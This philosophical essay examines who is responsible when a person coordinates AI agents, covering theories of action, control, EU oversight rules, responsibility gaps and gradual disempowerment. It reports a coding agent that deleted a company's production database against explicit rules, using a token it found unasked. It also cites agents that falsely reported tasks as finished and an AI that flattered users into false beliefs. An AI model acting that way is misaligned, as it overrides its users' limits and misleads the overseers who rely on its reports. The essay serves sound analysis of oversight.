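The analyst wrote every item on her list, so the list is clearly hers. It is less clear that the bus report is hers, because six agents searched, calculated and drafted, and she may have read only part of what they produced. But her name is on the cover, and if the client orders 60 buses because of an invented battery price, it will hold her responsible.

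She could be responsible for the report without being its author. A mother may have to pay for a window her son broke, even though she didn't break it. Authorship depends on whether the outcome counts as something the person did. Philosophers who have studied this mostly had in mind people acting directly, so applying their accounts to someone who works through others takes some interpretation.

### Four accounts of action

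The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1960s and 1970s that an action is something a person's reasons cause her to do. For example, her desire for light and her belief that the switch will provide it cause her to flip the switch. If the light also alerts a burglar outside, then flipping the switch and alerting the burglar are the same action, which is intentional under the first description but not under the second.

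The reasons also have to cause the action in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and is so unnerved by this wish that he loses his grip. His wish causes the man's fall, but he doesn't drop the man intentionally. Such accidents happen more easily with six agents. If the analyst hints in her brief that she hopes the buses are affordable, an agent may pick the lower price whenever two sources disagree. Her wish then causes a low total, although she never meant to understate the cost.

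Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), held that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. A man making soup can say so without looking in the pot. She imagined someone directing the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving reports. He could know what was being built only if he settled every detail in the right order, which would take a superhuman imagination. The analyst settles far less in her brief, so she has to open the files to find out most of what her agents have done.

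Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are parts of plans. A plan commits a person to an end and rules out conflicting options, but usually leaves details for later. When people act together, their smaller plans have to fit together. Bratman's theory isn't about delegation, but it suggests a test: an outcome is the coordinator's to the extent that it fills in her plan in a way the plan allows.

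A person can also act through someone else, a proxy, as Ludwig explains in *Proxy Agency* (2017). An investor who gives someone power of attorney over his investments buys and sells shares through her. He intentionally handles his investments this way, but he doesn't intentionally make the particular trades she chooses. This works for acts that get their force from other people's recognition, such as signing, announcing and selling. It doesn't work for buttering bread, which a person can't do by having someone else do it. The person must also have authorised the proxy. If a court-appointed guardian sells a child's property, we don't say that the child sold it.

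### An architect, a director, a patron and an unread approval

These accounts agree on whether some people who work through others count as authors, but disagree about the rest. The table applies them to an architect whose builders follow her drawings, a film director, a patron who commissions a portrait, and a person who approves every request without reading it.

| | Davidson: what she intends | Anscombe: what she knows without looking | Bratman: what her plan covers | Ludwig: what she does by proxy |
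|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | The building | Whatever her drawings settle, if the builders follow them | The building, including details she left to the builders | Nothing, unless someone signs for her |
| Film director | The film | Which takes she is choosing | The film, including improvisation she allows | Nothing, unless someone signs for her |
| Patron | Getting a portrait | That she is commissioning one | Getting a portrait | Only purchases the painter makes in her name |
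| Unread approver | Clearing her queue | That she is clicking "yes" | Clearing her queue | Possibly any transaction she approved |

The architect and the director decide enough about the design and the film to be their authors. The patron decides very little, which is why we say that Michelangelo, rather than the pope, painted the Sistine ceiling. Someone can also become an author late in the process. When an actor invents a line, the director learns about it by watching, but if she keeps the take, the line becomes part of her film. The analyst does the same when she reads a paragraph and decides to keep it. If she writes a brief and forwards whatever comes back, she is more like the patron.

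The accounts differ on requests that are approved unread. Suppose a person approves the forty-first request without reading it, and the request is to delete a folder. On Davidson's account, she deleted the folder unintentionally, just as the woman who flipped the light switch unintentionally alerted the burglar. On Anscombe's account, she can't say that she is deleting a folder until she looks. Yet authorisation doesn't always require knowledge of the details, since, as Ludwig points out, people can accept a contract without reading the fine print. So an unread approval can bind a person to an act she didn't intend to perform.

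### Whether an AI agent can be a proxy

Proxy agency may not apply to AI agents. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) argues that a proxy must itself be capable of intentional action and must accept the role. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that the law similarly requires an agent to agree to act under the principal's control, which software doesn't do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents under common law, but suggests that the case for applying agency law to them may grow stronger as they become more autonomous.

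*The Start Button Problem* (2025) goes further and argues that starting an AI system is more like activating a factory than delegating a task. In its view, everything the system then does, however adaptive, is automatic execution of the input. This is hard to reconcile with agents that ask for clarification or refuse a task. It is also unclear why automatic execution would rule out agency, since many philosophers think human decisions have causes too.

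If the argument is right, however, the analyst is more of an author. A person who butters bread with a machine has buttered it herself, because no one else's agency was involved. If the analyst's AI agents are proxies instead, she is the author only of what she authorised, and she can disown the rest. A coordinator who wants to escape responsibility therefore has a reason to call her software autonomous. The analyst did not intentionally invent a battery price on either view.

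Garcia-Godinez separates authorship from ownership. A dog's owner may have to pay for damage the dog does, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence, although neither is the author of what happened. Ownership fits the case of the invented price well, since the analyst chose to use the agents and benefits from their work.

### Control

People usually think that someone is to blame for a harm only if she had some control over it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), argue that the relevant kind is *guidance control*, which doesn't require the power to do otherwise. For example, suppose a learner turns right in a car with dual controls. If she hadn't, the instructor would have turned it right. She guided the car even though she couldn't have made it go elsewhere.

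A person has guidance control over an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is her own. For her to have guidance control over a consequence, what happens in the world must also depend suitably on what she does. The analyst meets these conditions when she reads the cost calculation and approves it, provided she would have rejected it if she had noticed an error. When she approves requests unread, she would click "yes" whatever they contained, so her clicking doesn't respond to the reasons against them.

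That doesn't automatically excuse her. A drunk driver may have little control at the moment he crashes, but he had control when he decided to drink. The analyst may likewise have chosen an arrangement that sent her 40 requests at a time. If her employer chose it, the employer bears much of the responsibility.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for *meaningful human control* in 2018, with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain both:

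- *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If the reasons were different, the system would behave differently.
- *Tracing* requires at least one person, among those who design or operate the system, who understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

Suppose the client plans to borrow money based on the report, so the analyst would rather leave a gap in the table than include a guess. Another client wants only a rough idea and would prefer the guess. A workflow that tracks these reasons leaves the cell blank for the first client and enters a figure marked as an estimate for the second. If the extraction agent enters a plausible figure in both cases, it fails the test, even if the figure is right.

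A system can respond to immediate reasons and still miss the larger ones. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. The bus report could likewise have the right format, dates and arithmetic but be useless for deciding whether to borrow.

Tracing fails if the necessary knowledge is split between people. The AI company's engineers may know how often the model invents figures but nothing about the client, while the analyst knows the client but not the failure rate. She can partly remedy this by running the extraction agent on tenders she has already read and counting its errors.

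### The EU's rules on oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output, and monitor, override and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

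These rules support tracing more than tracking. They require people who understand the system and can halt it, but a system that people can reliably stop may still fail to respond to the reasons that matter.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products covered by existing EU safety law, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

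The bus report probably isn't high-risk. If the analyst used the same six agents to rank applicants for bus-driving jobs, that use would be much more likely to count as high-risk.

### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues doubt that people can control an agent well enough by watching it. Approving every step defeats the purpose of having an agent, and someone who checks only the overall results may notice a harm too late. They want people to exercise control mainly before the agent starts, which they call *anticipatory oversight*.

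Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a full calendar or an unfamiliar name. But students tend to ask at short notice, so after a week the agent has turned away mostly students, whom the leader has a duty to supervise. The bus report could go wrong in a similar way. If an agent always chooses the lower of two credible prices, and that price is 10% below the other, each choice is defensible, but the total is about 5% lower than if the agent had averaged each pair.

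The remedy is a *normative agenda*, a written account of the terms on which the agent acts. The analyst's agenda might contain:

- *Purposes:* find out whether the company can afford electric buses by 2032.
- *Boundaries:* don't contact suppliers, and don't enter a price without a source.
- *Considerations:* this client would rather see a gap than a guess.
- *Triggers for asking her:* fewer than three tenders for any type of bus.

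After each run, the research leader compares the agents' work with the agenda and revises the agenda. She may discover only from the pattern in what she rejects that she cares more about students than her instructions implied.

Baum and colleagues argue that someone who does all this is fulfilling a duty that comes with her role, and that she must answer for harms within its scope even if she did nothing wrong. Under this *strict moral answerability*, people with a stake in the outcome can demand an explanation from her. She may justify what happened, excuse it or apologise, and is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it.

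The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can't be answerable for a harm if she had no opportunity at the time to respond to the reasons against it. The reply is that she could have taken precautions earlier. This is convincing for familiar kinds of harm, such as a leaked document, but less so for a kind nobody had imagined, because she couldn't have taken precautions specifically against it.

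An agenda can also create an illusion of control, since a company can write one, file the logs and change nothing. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this and think their requirements make such pretence easier to recognise, though the requirements don't prevent it. The method also needs regular attention from the person in charge, who already has little to spare. Luck still matters too, because two equally careful people may write different agendas, and only one may happen to cover the case that arises.

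A more basic difficulty is that writing down limits doesn't ensure that agents follow them. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks that the state of the system showed were unfinished. They conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents reliably follow an agenda and people can inspect and revise it. They don't cover cases where several people are in charge, agents negotiate with one another, or an institution is the principal. Many company workflows have at least one of these features.

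### Blame and credit

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does only if they can control and predict it. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour, so at some point nobody can predict it well enough. If the machine then causes harm, blaming anyone seems unfair.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. One reason is that people can be at fault for taking a risk without predicting the particular result. Someone who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a park is to blame if it bites someone, even though she couldn't have predicted whom. Daniel Tigard also points out that holding someone responsible can mean several things besides blaming them. Baum and colleagues think there is usually too much responsibility. They argue that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided,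 so the analyst has no less to answer for when the provider must also answer for a harm.

Part of this dispute comes from two uses of the word "responsible". Matthias was looking for someone who had enough control to deserve blame. Under strict answerability, the responsible person owes an explanation but may have an excellent excuse, so there can still be harms that nobody deserves blame for. Such harms should be less common than Matthias feared, because developers and users now know a lot about how agents fail. Strict answerability also doesn't settle who must pay, as Baum and colleagues accept.

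People can make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone*. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The analyst would be one if her company named her as the human in the loop without giving her enough time to check the requests. If 20 requests arrive every hour and each takes six minutes to check, one hour's requests would take her two hours.

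Credit raises a related problem. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation creates *achievement gaps*, in which work produces something valuable but people have done too little for it to count as their achievement. Credit depends partly on how much skill and effort a person put in. If the analyst forwards an excellent report unread, she has achieved very little. If she finds the invented price and works out which routes the company should convert first, that work is her achievement, even though agents wrote every sentence of the report.

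A coordinator who skips a check she should have made deserves blame, but she doesn't earn praise merely by approving good work. A company that leaves people only the job of approving can therefore make them answerable for its failures while giving them little credit for its successes.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, when the agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Leib (2026) reported the case for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

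The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when its login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, adds that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. He had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. Railway's system required no confirmation. The deletion took about nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. The most recent backup he could then recover was three months old.

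Crane had set limits in advance. He wrote in his post that both Cursor's instructions and his project's own rules prohibited destructive actions that nobody had asked for. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. This "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whatever the cause was. But the case shows that a written rule can fail when the agent has the means to break it.

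The theories of action largely imply that Crane wasn't the intentional author of the deletion. He helped cause it by starting the agent, but he learned about it by observation, and it contradicted his plan. If the agent was his proxy, it exceeded its authority.

That defence might not protect a principal whose agent was human. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a principal can be bound by *ostensible authority*, where the principal's words or conduct lead someone else to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Railway's computers accept a valid token as permission. But Crane created the token for another purpose, and Railway had given it far wider powers than he knew about, so it isn't clear that his conduct suggested the agent had permission.

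He also could not have stopped the deletion by watching. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that he was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing. The deletion took nine seconds, which is too short to notice a wrong command, understand it and intervene. Blaming him for not stopping it would treat him as a moral crumple zone.

He had more control beforehand, as did the companies involved. Crane stored the token where the agent could find it and relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted with the volume. His ignorance of the token's powers is easier to excuse, since he says Railway gave no warning when he created it. Railway allowed a single command to erase live data, and Cursor advertised guardrails that didn't stop its agent. Anthropic supplied the model that generated the command. Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway, but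 he wrote as an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers. In his account, several parties bear some responsibility, so it is poor evidence of a responsibility gap. His own customers could also demand an explanation from him, whichever supplier was most at fault.

Luck affected how bad the outcome was. Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Without those backups, Crane's customers would have lost three months of reservations for good, even though his decisions would have been no more careless.

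Railway has since added a delay before such deletions take effect. This gives customers more control and therefore more responsibility. Someone who sees a deletion in time to stop it and does nothing will find it harder to say that the agent acted alone.

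## Whether the person's goals remain their own

A coordinator who can stop every agent in time may still be working towards a goal that one of them gave her. Suppose the client asks the analyst for advice about electric buses without saying what it wants to know. An AI suggests the question "Which plan costs least over ten years?", ranks four plans by cost and drafts a recommendation to lease. The analyst checks every figure, agrees with the recommendation and signs the report, but the AI chose both the question and the standard for ranking the plans.

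Whether this is a problem depends on her *autonomy*. A person is autonomous when her own goals and values govern what she does, but philosophers disagree about what makes a goal someone's own.

### What makes a goal one's own

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people differ from other animals because they care about which of their desires they act on. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a person's *will* as the desire that produces action, and a *second-order volition* as wanting a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a *wanton*.

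Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his craving and wants to act on a different desire, so when he takes the drug, he acts against his own will in an important sense. The other is a wanton, who doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers have also used his idea to define autonomy. By this standard, keeping costs low is the analyst's own goal if she reflects on it and wants it to guide her report.

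The historical objection is that someone else can produce the reflection too. Alfred Mele imagined Ann, a philosopher who works constantly because she long ago decided that philosophy matters most, and her easygoing colleague Beth. Their dean has Beth secretly brainwashed so that she wakes up with Ann's values. Beth now endorses her desires as sincerely as Ann does, but they don't seem to be her own. To meet this objection, John Christman added the condition that the person wouldn't have resisted the process that produced her desire if she had paid attention to it. She needn't have chosen the process, since nobody chooses their upbringing.

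Supporters of *relational autonomy*, including Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, point out that people learn to reflect on their goals from parents, teachers and friends, and still need other people's help and respect afterward. A person can therefore depend on others and be autonomous. Some relational theorists, such as Marina Oshana, add that a person under someone else's power isn't autonomous, even if she is content with the arrangement.

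### A question, a ranking and a verdict

The analyst passes Frankfurt's test if she considers whether cost should decide the matter and concludes that it should. If she never thinks about it, she resembles a wanton in this one respect.

Whether Christman's condition is met depends on why the AI suggested cost. The AI may have done so because the client's letters keep mentioning debts, which she would accept as a good reason. Or it may have chosen cost because tenders contain many prices and little about reliability. She would probably object to that reason, because passengers on the hill routes care whether the bus arrives. The suggested question would look the same in both cases, so the condition is hard for her to apply.

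On the relational view, a person may take an AI's advice, but whether her goals remain her own depends on whether she can dispute the question, ask someone else and reject the verdict without being punished for it. If her employer requires a written justification whenever she departs from the AI's recommendation, but not when she agrees, the employer is pressing her to adopt the AI's goals.

The choice of question can determine the conclusion even if every figure is right. Suppose leasing scores 9 out of 10 for cost and 5 for reliability, while buying scores 6 and 9. If cost counts for 80% of the total and reliability for 20%, leasing wins 8.2 to 6.6. If they count equally, buying wins 7.5 to 7. An analyst could check all four scores without noticing that the weights decided the result.

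A goal suggested by an AI can still become a person's own. If a colleague had suggested the same goal and the person had adopted it after thinking it over, few people would say that the person had lost their autonomy. The AI's suggestion is more worrying when the person can't find out the reasons for it, or is too busy to consider other goals.

### The extended will

People can also have goals of their own and fail to act on them. *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy* (Anderson, 2013) distinguishes "executive autonomy", the ability to carry out intentions one has chosen autonomously, from "legislative" autonomy, which concerns the choice itself. The best argument that AI can strengthen autonomy concerns executive autonomy.

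*Procrastination and the Extended Will* (Heath and Anderson, 2009) applies the idea of the extended mind to self-control. Heath and Anderson argue that much of what looks like willpower comes from arranging one's life to seldom need it. Their main example is procrastination, in which someone delays an unpleasant task even though she knows waiting will make it worse and has reason to expect she will regret it.

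In *hyperbolic discounting*, the same delay matters far more when it is close. A simple version divides a cost by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose checking tenders takes an analyst 10 units of effort on Monday or 15 on Tuesday, when she will have forgotten the details. A week before that Monday, checking on Monday feels like 10/8, or 1.25, and checking on Tuesday feels like 15/9, or 1.67, so she plans to do it on Monday. When Monday comes, doing it now feels like 10 and waiting feels like 15/2, or 7.5, so she puts it off.

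A deadline can fix this. Suppose she has promised a colleague the result by Monday evening, and breaking the promise would add 10 units of embarrassment on Tuesday. Waiting then feels like 25/2, or 12.5, so she does the check on Monday. The deadline limits her options that day, but it helps her follow her own plan.

Heath and Anderson sort supports in a person's surroundings into three types, and AI could provide all of them:

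- *Triggers* set off an action, like running shoes in front of the coffee maker. An AI could remind the analyst to compare the years of the prices as soon as the table appears.
- *Chutes* make a good action easier to begin. It could open each tender at the right page.
- *Ladders* make a distraction harder to reach. It could hold back messages about trams until the report is done.

Heath and Anderson also mention supports that people benefit from without choosing them. British pubs used to close fairly early, and television stations stopped broadcasting around midnight, which made it easier to go to bed on time. Heath and Anderson recognise that praising unchosen supports can lead to paternalism. Christman's condition offers one safeguard, since a helpful default would pass only if the user wouldn't object after learning how it worked.

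If Heath and Anderson are right, a drop in performance after someone loses a support doesn't show that the support had weakened her autonomy. They note that new college students procrastinate unusually often, and attribute this to the loss of supports the students had at home. When Liu and colleagues removed AI without warning, people solved fewer problems. This drop shows that people had come to depend on the AI, but dependence on a reliable support that serves their goals may be harmless.

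### AI as a source of executive function

In most proposals for people to coordinate AI, the person supplies the executive function. Some people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which often makes it hard to plan, start and finish tasks, have AI supply it instead. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Live Better with ADHD*, from the US ADHD association CHADD, reports that adults in CHADD's support groups use ChatGPT and the app Goblin Tools to break down complex tasks.

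Autistic people have described similar uses. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), one user says ChatGPT "lets you outsource your executive functions". Another, who had "task paralysis", typed in everything that needed doing and asked the AI to set priorities. Having the AI break a chosen task into steps supports executive autonomy, but letting it set priorities can also influence which goals a person pursues.

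*Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (Shah, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) presents Tether 2.0, an assistant that asks about a task, turns the answers into a checklist and then helps with coding, debugging and review. It also records which window is active and how long the computer has been idle, so it can prompt someone who has drifted off task and remind them where they stopped.

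The researchers showed a video of Tether to 16 people, most of whom study software, computing or psychology, and asked how well it could help. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave an average of 4.00 for breaking tasks down and 3.81 for starting them, but only 3.31 for finishing them. They rated the risk of distraction (3.19) slightly above the likelihood that engineers would adopt the tool (3.13). Some feared that junior developers would come to depend on it and stop asking senior colleagues for help.

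One engineer with ADHD used Tether for about two weeks. He found that its notifications pushed him back to work and that it helped him notice when he was distracted. He was more positive than the 16 about its help with finishing tasks. But one user's opinion can't show that he got more done, and two weeks is too short to rule out a novelty effect.

*Adolescents’ use and perceived usefulness of generative AI for schoolwork* found that, among teenagers who used AI, those with more executive-function problems considered it more useful for schoolwork. The data didn't show whether the AI helped them with assignments they had begun or did the whole assignment. The first use could help students do their own work, while the second might replace it.

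Who chooses the goals also matters for people with ADHD. *r/ADHD* (2026) notes a criticism that research on ADHD technology has put normal behaviour ahead of users' own goals. Tether's engineer wanted a stronger prompt when he spent too long on something unrelated to work. If his employer had installed the same prompt to keep him at his desk, that prompt would be harder to call an extension of his will.

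### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for evidence that AI weakens autonomy in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They searched for three problems:

- *Reality distortion:* the AI confirms a false belief, such as that intelligence agencies are stalking the user.
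- *Value judgment distortion:* the user lets the AI make moral judgments, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion:* the user hands over decisions or actions that should express her values, such as what to write to an ex.

Neither deferring to an AI nor losing a skill counted as disempowerment by itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, can still go where she wants with GPS.

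A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for these problems. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two problems was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 such conversations. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, the highest rate of any topic, compared with less than 1% of those about software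 development.

The researchers also found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% that they had acted against their values. Some users had sent messages written by the AI and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures may be too low, because many people who regret a message won't return to tell the AI. But classification errors matter a great deal at such low rates. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% of conversations given that rating.

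In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their values.

Frankfurt's test explains the low ratings, since people who regretted their messages had acted in a way they didn't endorse. It is less useful for someone who happily believes a conspiracy theory. She may fully endorse her desire to expose the plot, even though she formed that desire because an AI kept agreeing with her. Christman's condition is more useful here if she would have objected had she learned that the AI was only flattering her.

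A company that trains its models to win users' approval might therefore make these problems worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 invented prompts, using a *preference model*, a model that predicts which answers people will like and is used to train AI systems. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers.

The low rate in software development is only partly reassuring for the analyst, because the study looked for people who handed over recognisable moral judgments or personal decisions. It may have missed value judgments that look like technical details, such as an AI giving cost 80% of the weight in a ranking of buses.

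### Reverse centaurs

The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow is more concerned about workers whose employers use machines to direct them. His 2025 speech *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, published on Pluralistic, uses *centaur* for a person assisted by a machine, such as someone driving a car, and *reverse centaur* for a person who serves as the machine's assistant.

Doctorow's example is an Amazon delivery driver surrounded by AI cameras. They deduct points if he looks in the wrong direction, check whether he is singing and report him if he misses his quota. The van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the door, so the system uses him for those parts of the job and sets his pace.

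He also describes two ways a hospital could use AI to read x-rays. In the first, the AI gives radiologists a second opinion, and they look again when it suspects a missed tumour. Each reads 98 x-rays a day instead of 100, but they find more tumours. In the second, the hospital fires nine in ten of its radiologists, saving $20 million a year, and pays half of that to the AI company. The rest sign off on the AI's diagnoses and take the blame for its mistakes. If the number of x-rays stays the same, each of them must approve 1,000 a day, or one every 29 seconds over eight hours.

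Doctorow's claim that AI can't do people's jobs and only guesses the next word is out of date, because agents can now complete programming work that would take a skilled person more than a day. His account of the reverse centaur doesn't depend on that claim. A more accurate AI would miss fewer tumours, but the radiologist would still have 29 seconds for each x-ray and would find it even harder to stay alert for a rare mistake. His evidence about employers' intentions is weaker, because he infers them largely from what AI companies promise investors.

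The driver may endorse his decision to keep the job, since he wants to pay his rent. Oshana's view better explains why he lacks autonomy at work. Someone else has power over where he looks and how fast he moves, and he can't safely refuse. The experienced programmers Doctorow considers centaurs decide for themselves when to use AI.

The analyst could become a centaur or a reverse centaur with the same six agents. She is a centaur if she decides which questions deserve an hour's thought. She is closer to a reverse centaur if her employer sees that agents spend most of their time waiting for people and sets a target for how quickly she must answer them, because the agents' schedule then determines how long she can think about each decision.

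### Gradual disempowerment

An employer may set such a target because its competitors have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that pressures like this could eventually cause humanity to lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, even without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in what AI can do.

People start to lose their role in decisions because of competition. Suppose two consultancies advise on public transport. One has an analyst choose the question and weigh the options, while the other leaves this to AI and charges a tenth as much. If clients can't see a difference in quality, the first company must do the same or lose business. Each client makes a sensible choice, but together they remove people from decisions about public transport. The same could happen with hiring, news and government benefits.

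When institutions need people less, they have less reason to listen to them. A company has to take a strike seriously if it can't run without its workers. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages can't ignore a general strike for long, but one that gets 10% from wages and most of the rest from automated companies might be able to. People could keep the right to vote and complain while losing much of the bargaining power that makes institutions respect those rights.

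Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that before people have to compete with independent AI agents, they may compete with teams of people and AI. If people in the most successful teams accept the AI's goals without much thought, important work could stop reflecting human values even though a person signs all of it.

A citizen might understand her situation, endorse all her desires and have formed them freely, yet have no effective way to influence her city. That would be a different loss from being misled in a conversation. Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts don't capture it, because they concern her desires and not her power to act on them.

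The argument is plausible, but nobody has observed the whole process. Its first step also requires AI to make decisions well enough that customers don't mind if no people are involved. For now, models are poor at judging which findings matter, so companies have a reason to keep people for such decisions.

### Law, ownership and other replies

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is open to doubt, because people who are losing their jobs and influence may resist while they still have power, by voting for restrictions, striking or refusing to buy from automated companies. But a gradual loss is harder to organise against than a sudden one, particularly if each step makes something cheaper.

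A second reply is that people can stay in charge through law and ownership even if nobody needs their work. Shareholders can vote to replace a company's directors without working there, and pensioners vote in elections on the same terms as everyone else. Legislators could require human directors, bar AI systems from owning property and give every citizen a share in automated companies. Someone who thinks people are entitled to govern regardless of their skill has good reason to support such laws.

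These protections depend on institutions continuing to enforce them. Norway earns a great deal from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and is still a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and many other oil states are not democracies. This suggests that citizens should secure their rights before their work loses its value. Ownership is also very unequal today, so relying on it alone might keep a few wealthy people in charge and leave most others with little say.

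Kulveit and colleagues think people can manage the risk by limiting AI's influence and strengthening their own, but expect this to take international coordination and extensive regulation. AI could help people strengthen their influence. A residents' group that could never afford an analyst might use an AI to check the bus company's budget and show that the company's ranking leaves out the hill routes. The company could respond using its own AI, probably a better one, but the residents would at least be able to challenge the question the company had asked.

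Owners could also give up control voluntarily. Suppose the bus company's shareholders let an AI choose their directors, and the directors approve whatever plan it recommends. The shareholders could overrule it at the next annual meeting, but only if some of them still had their own idea of what the buses are for.
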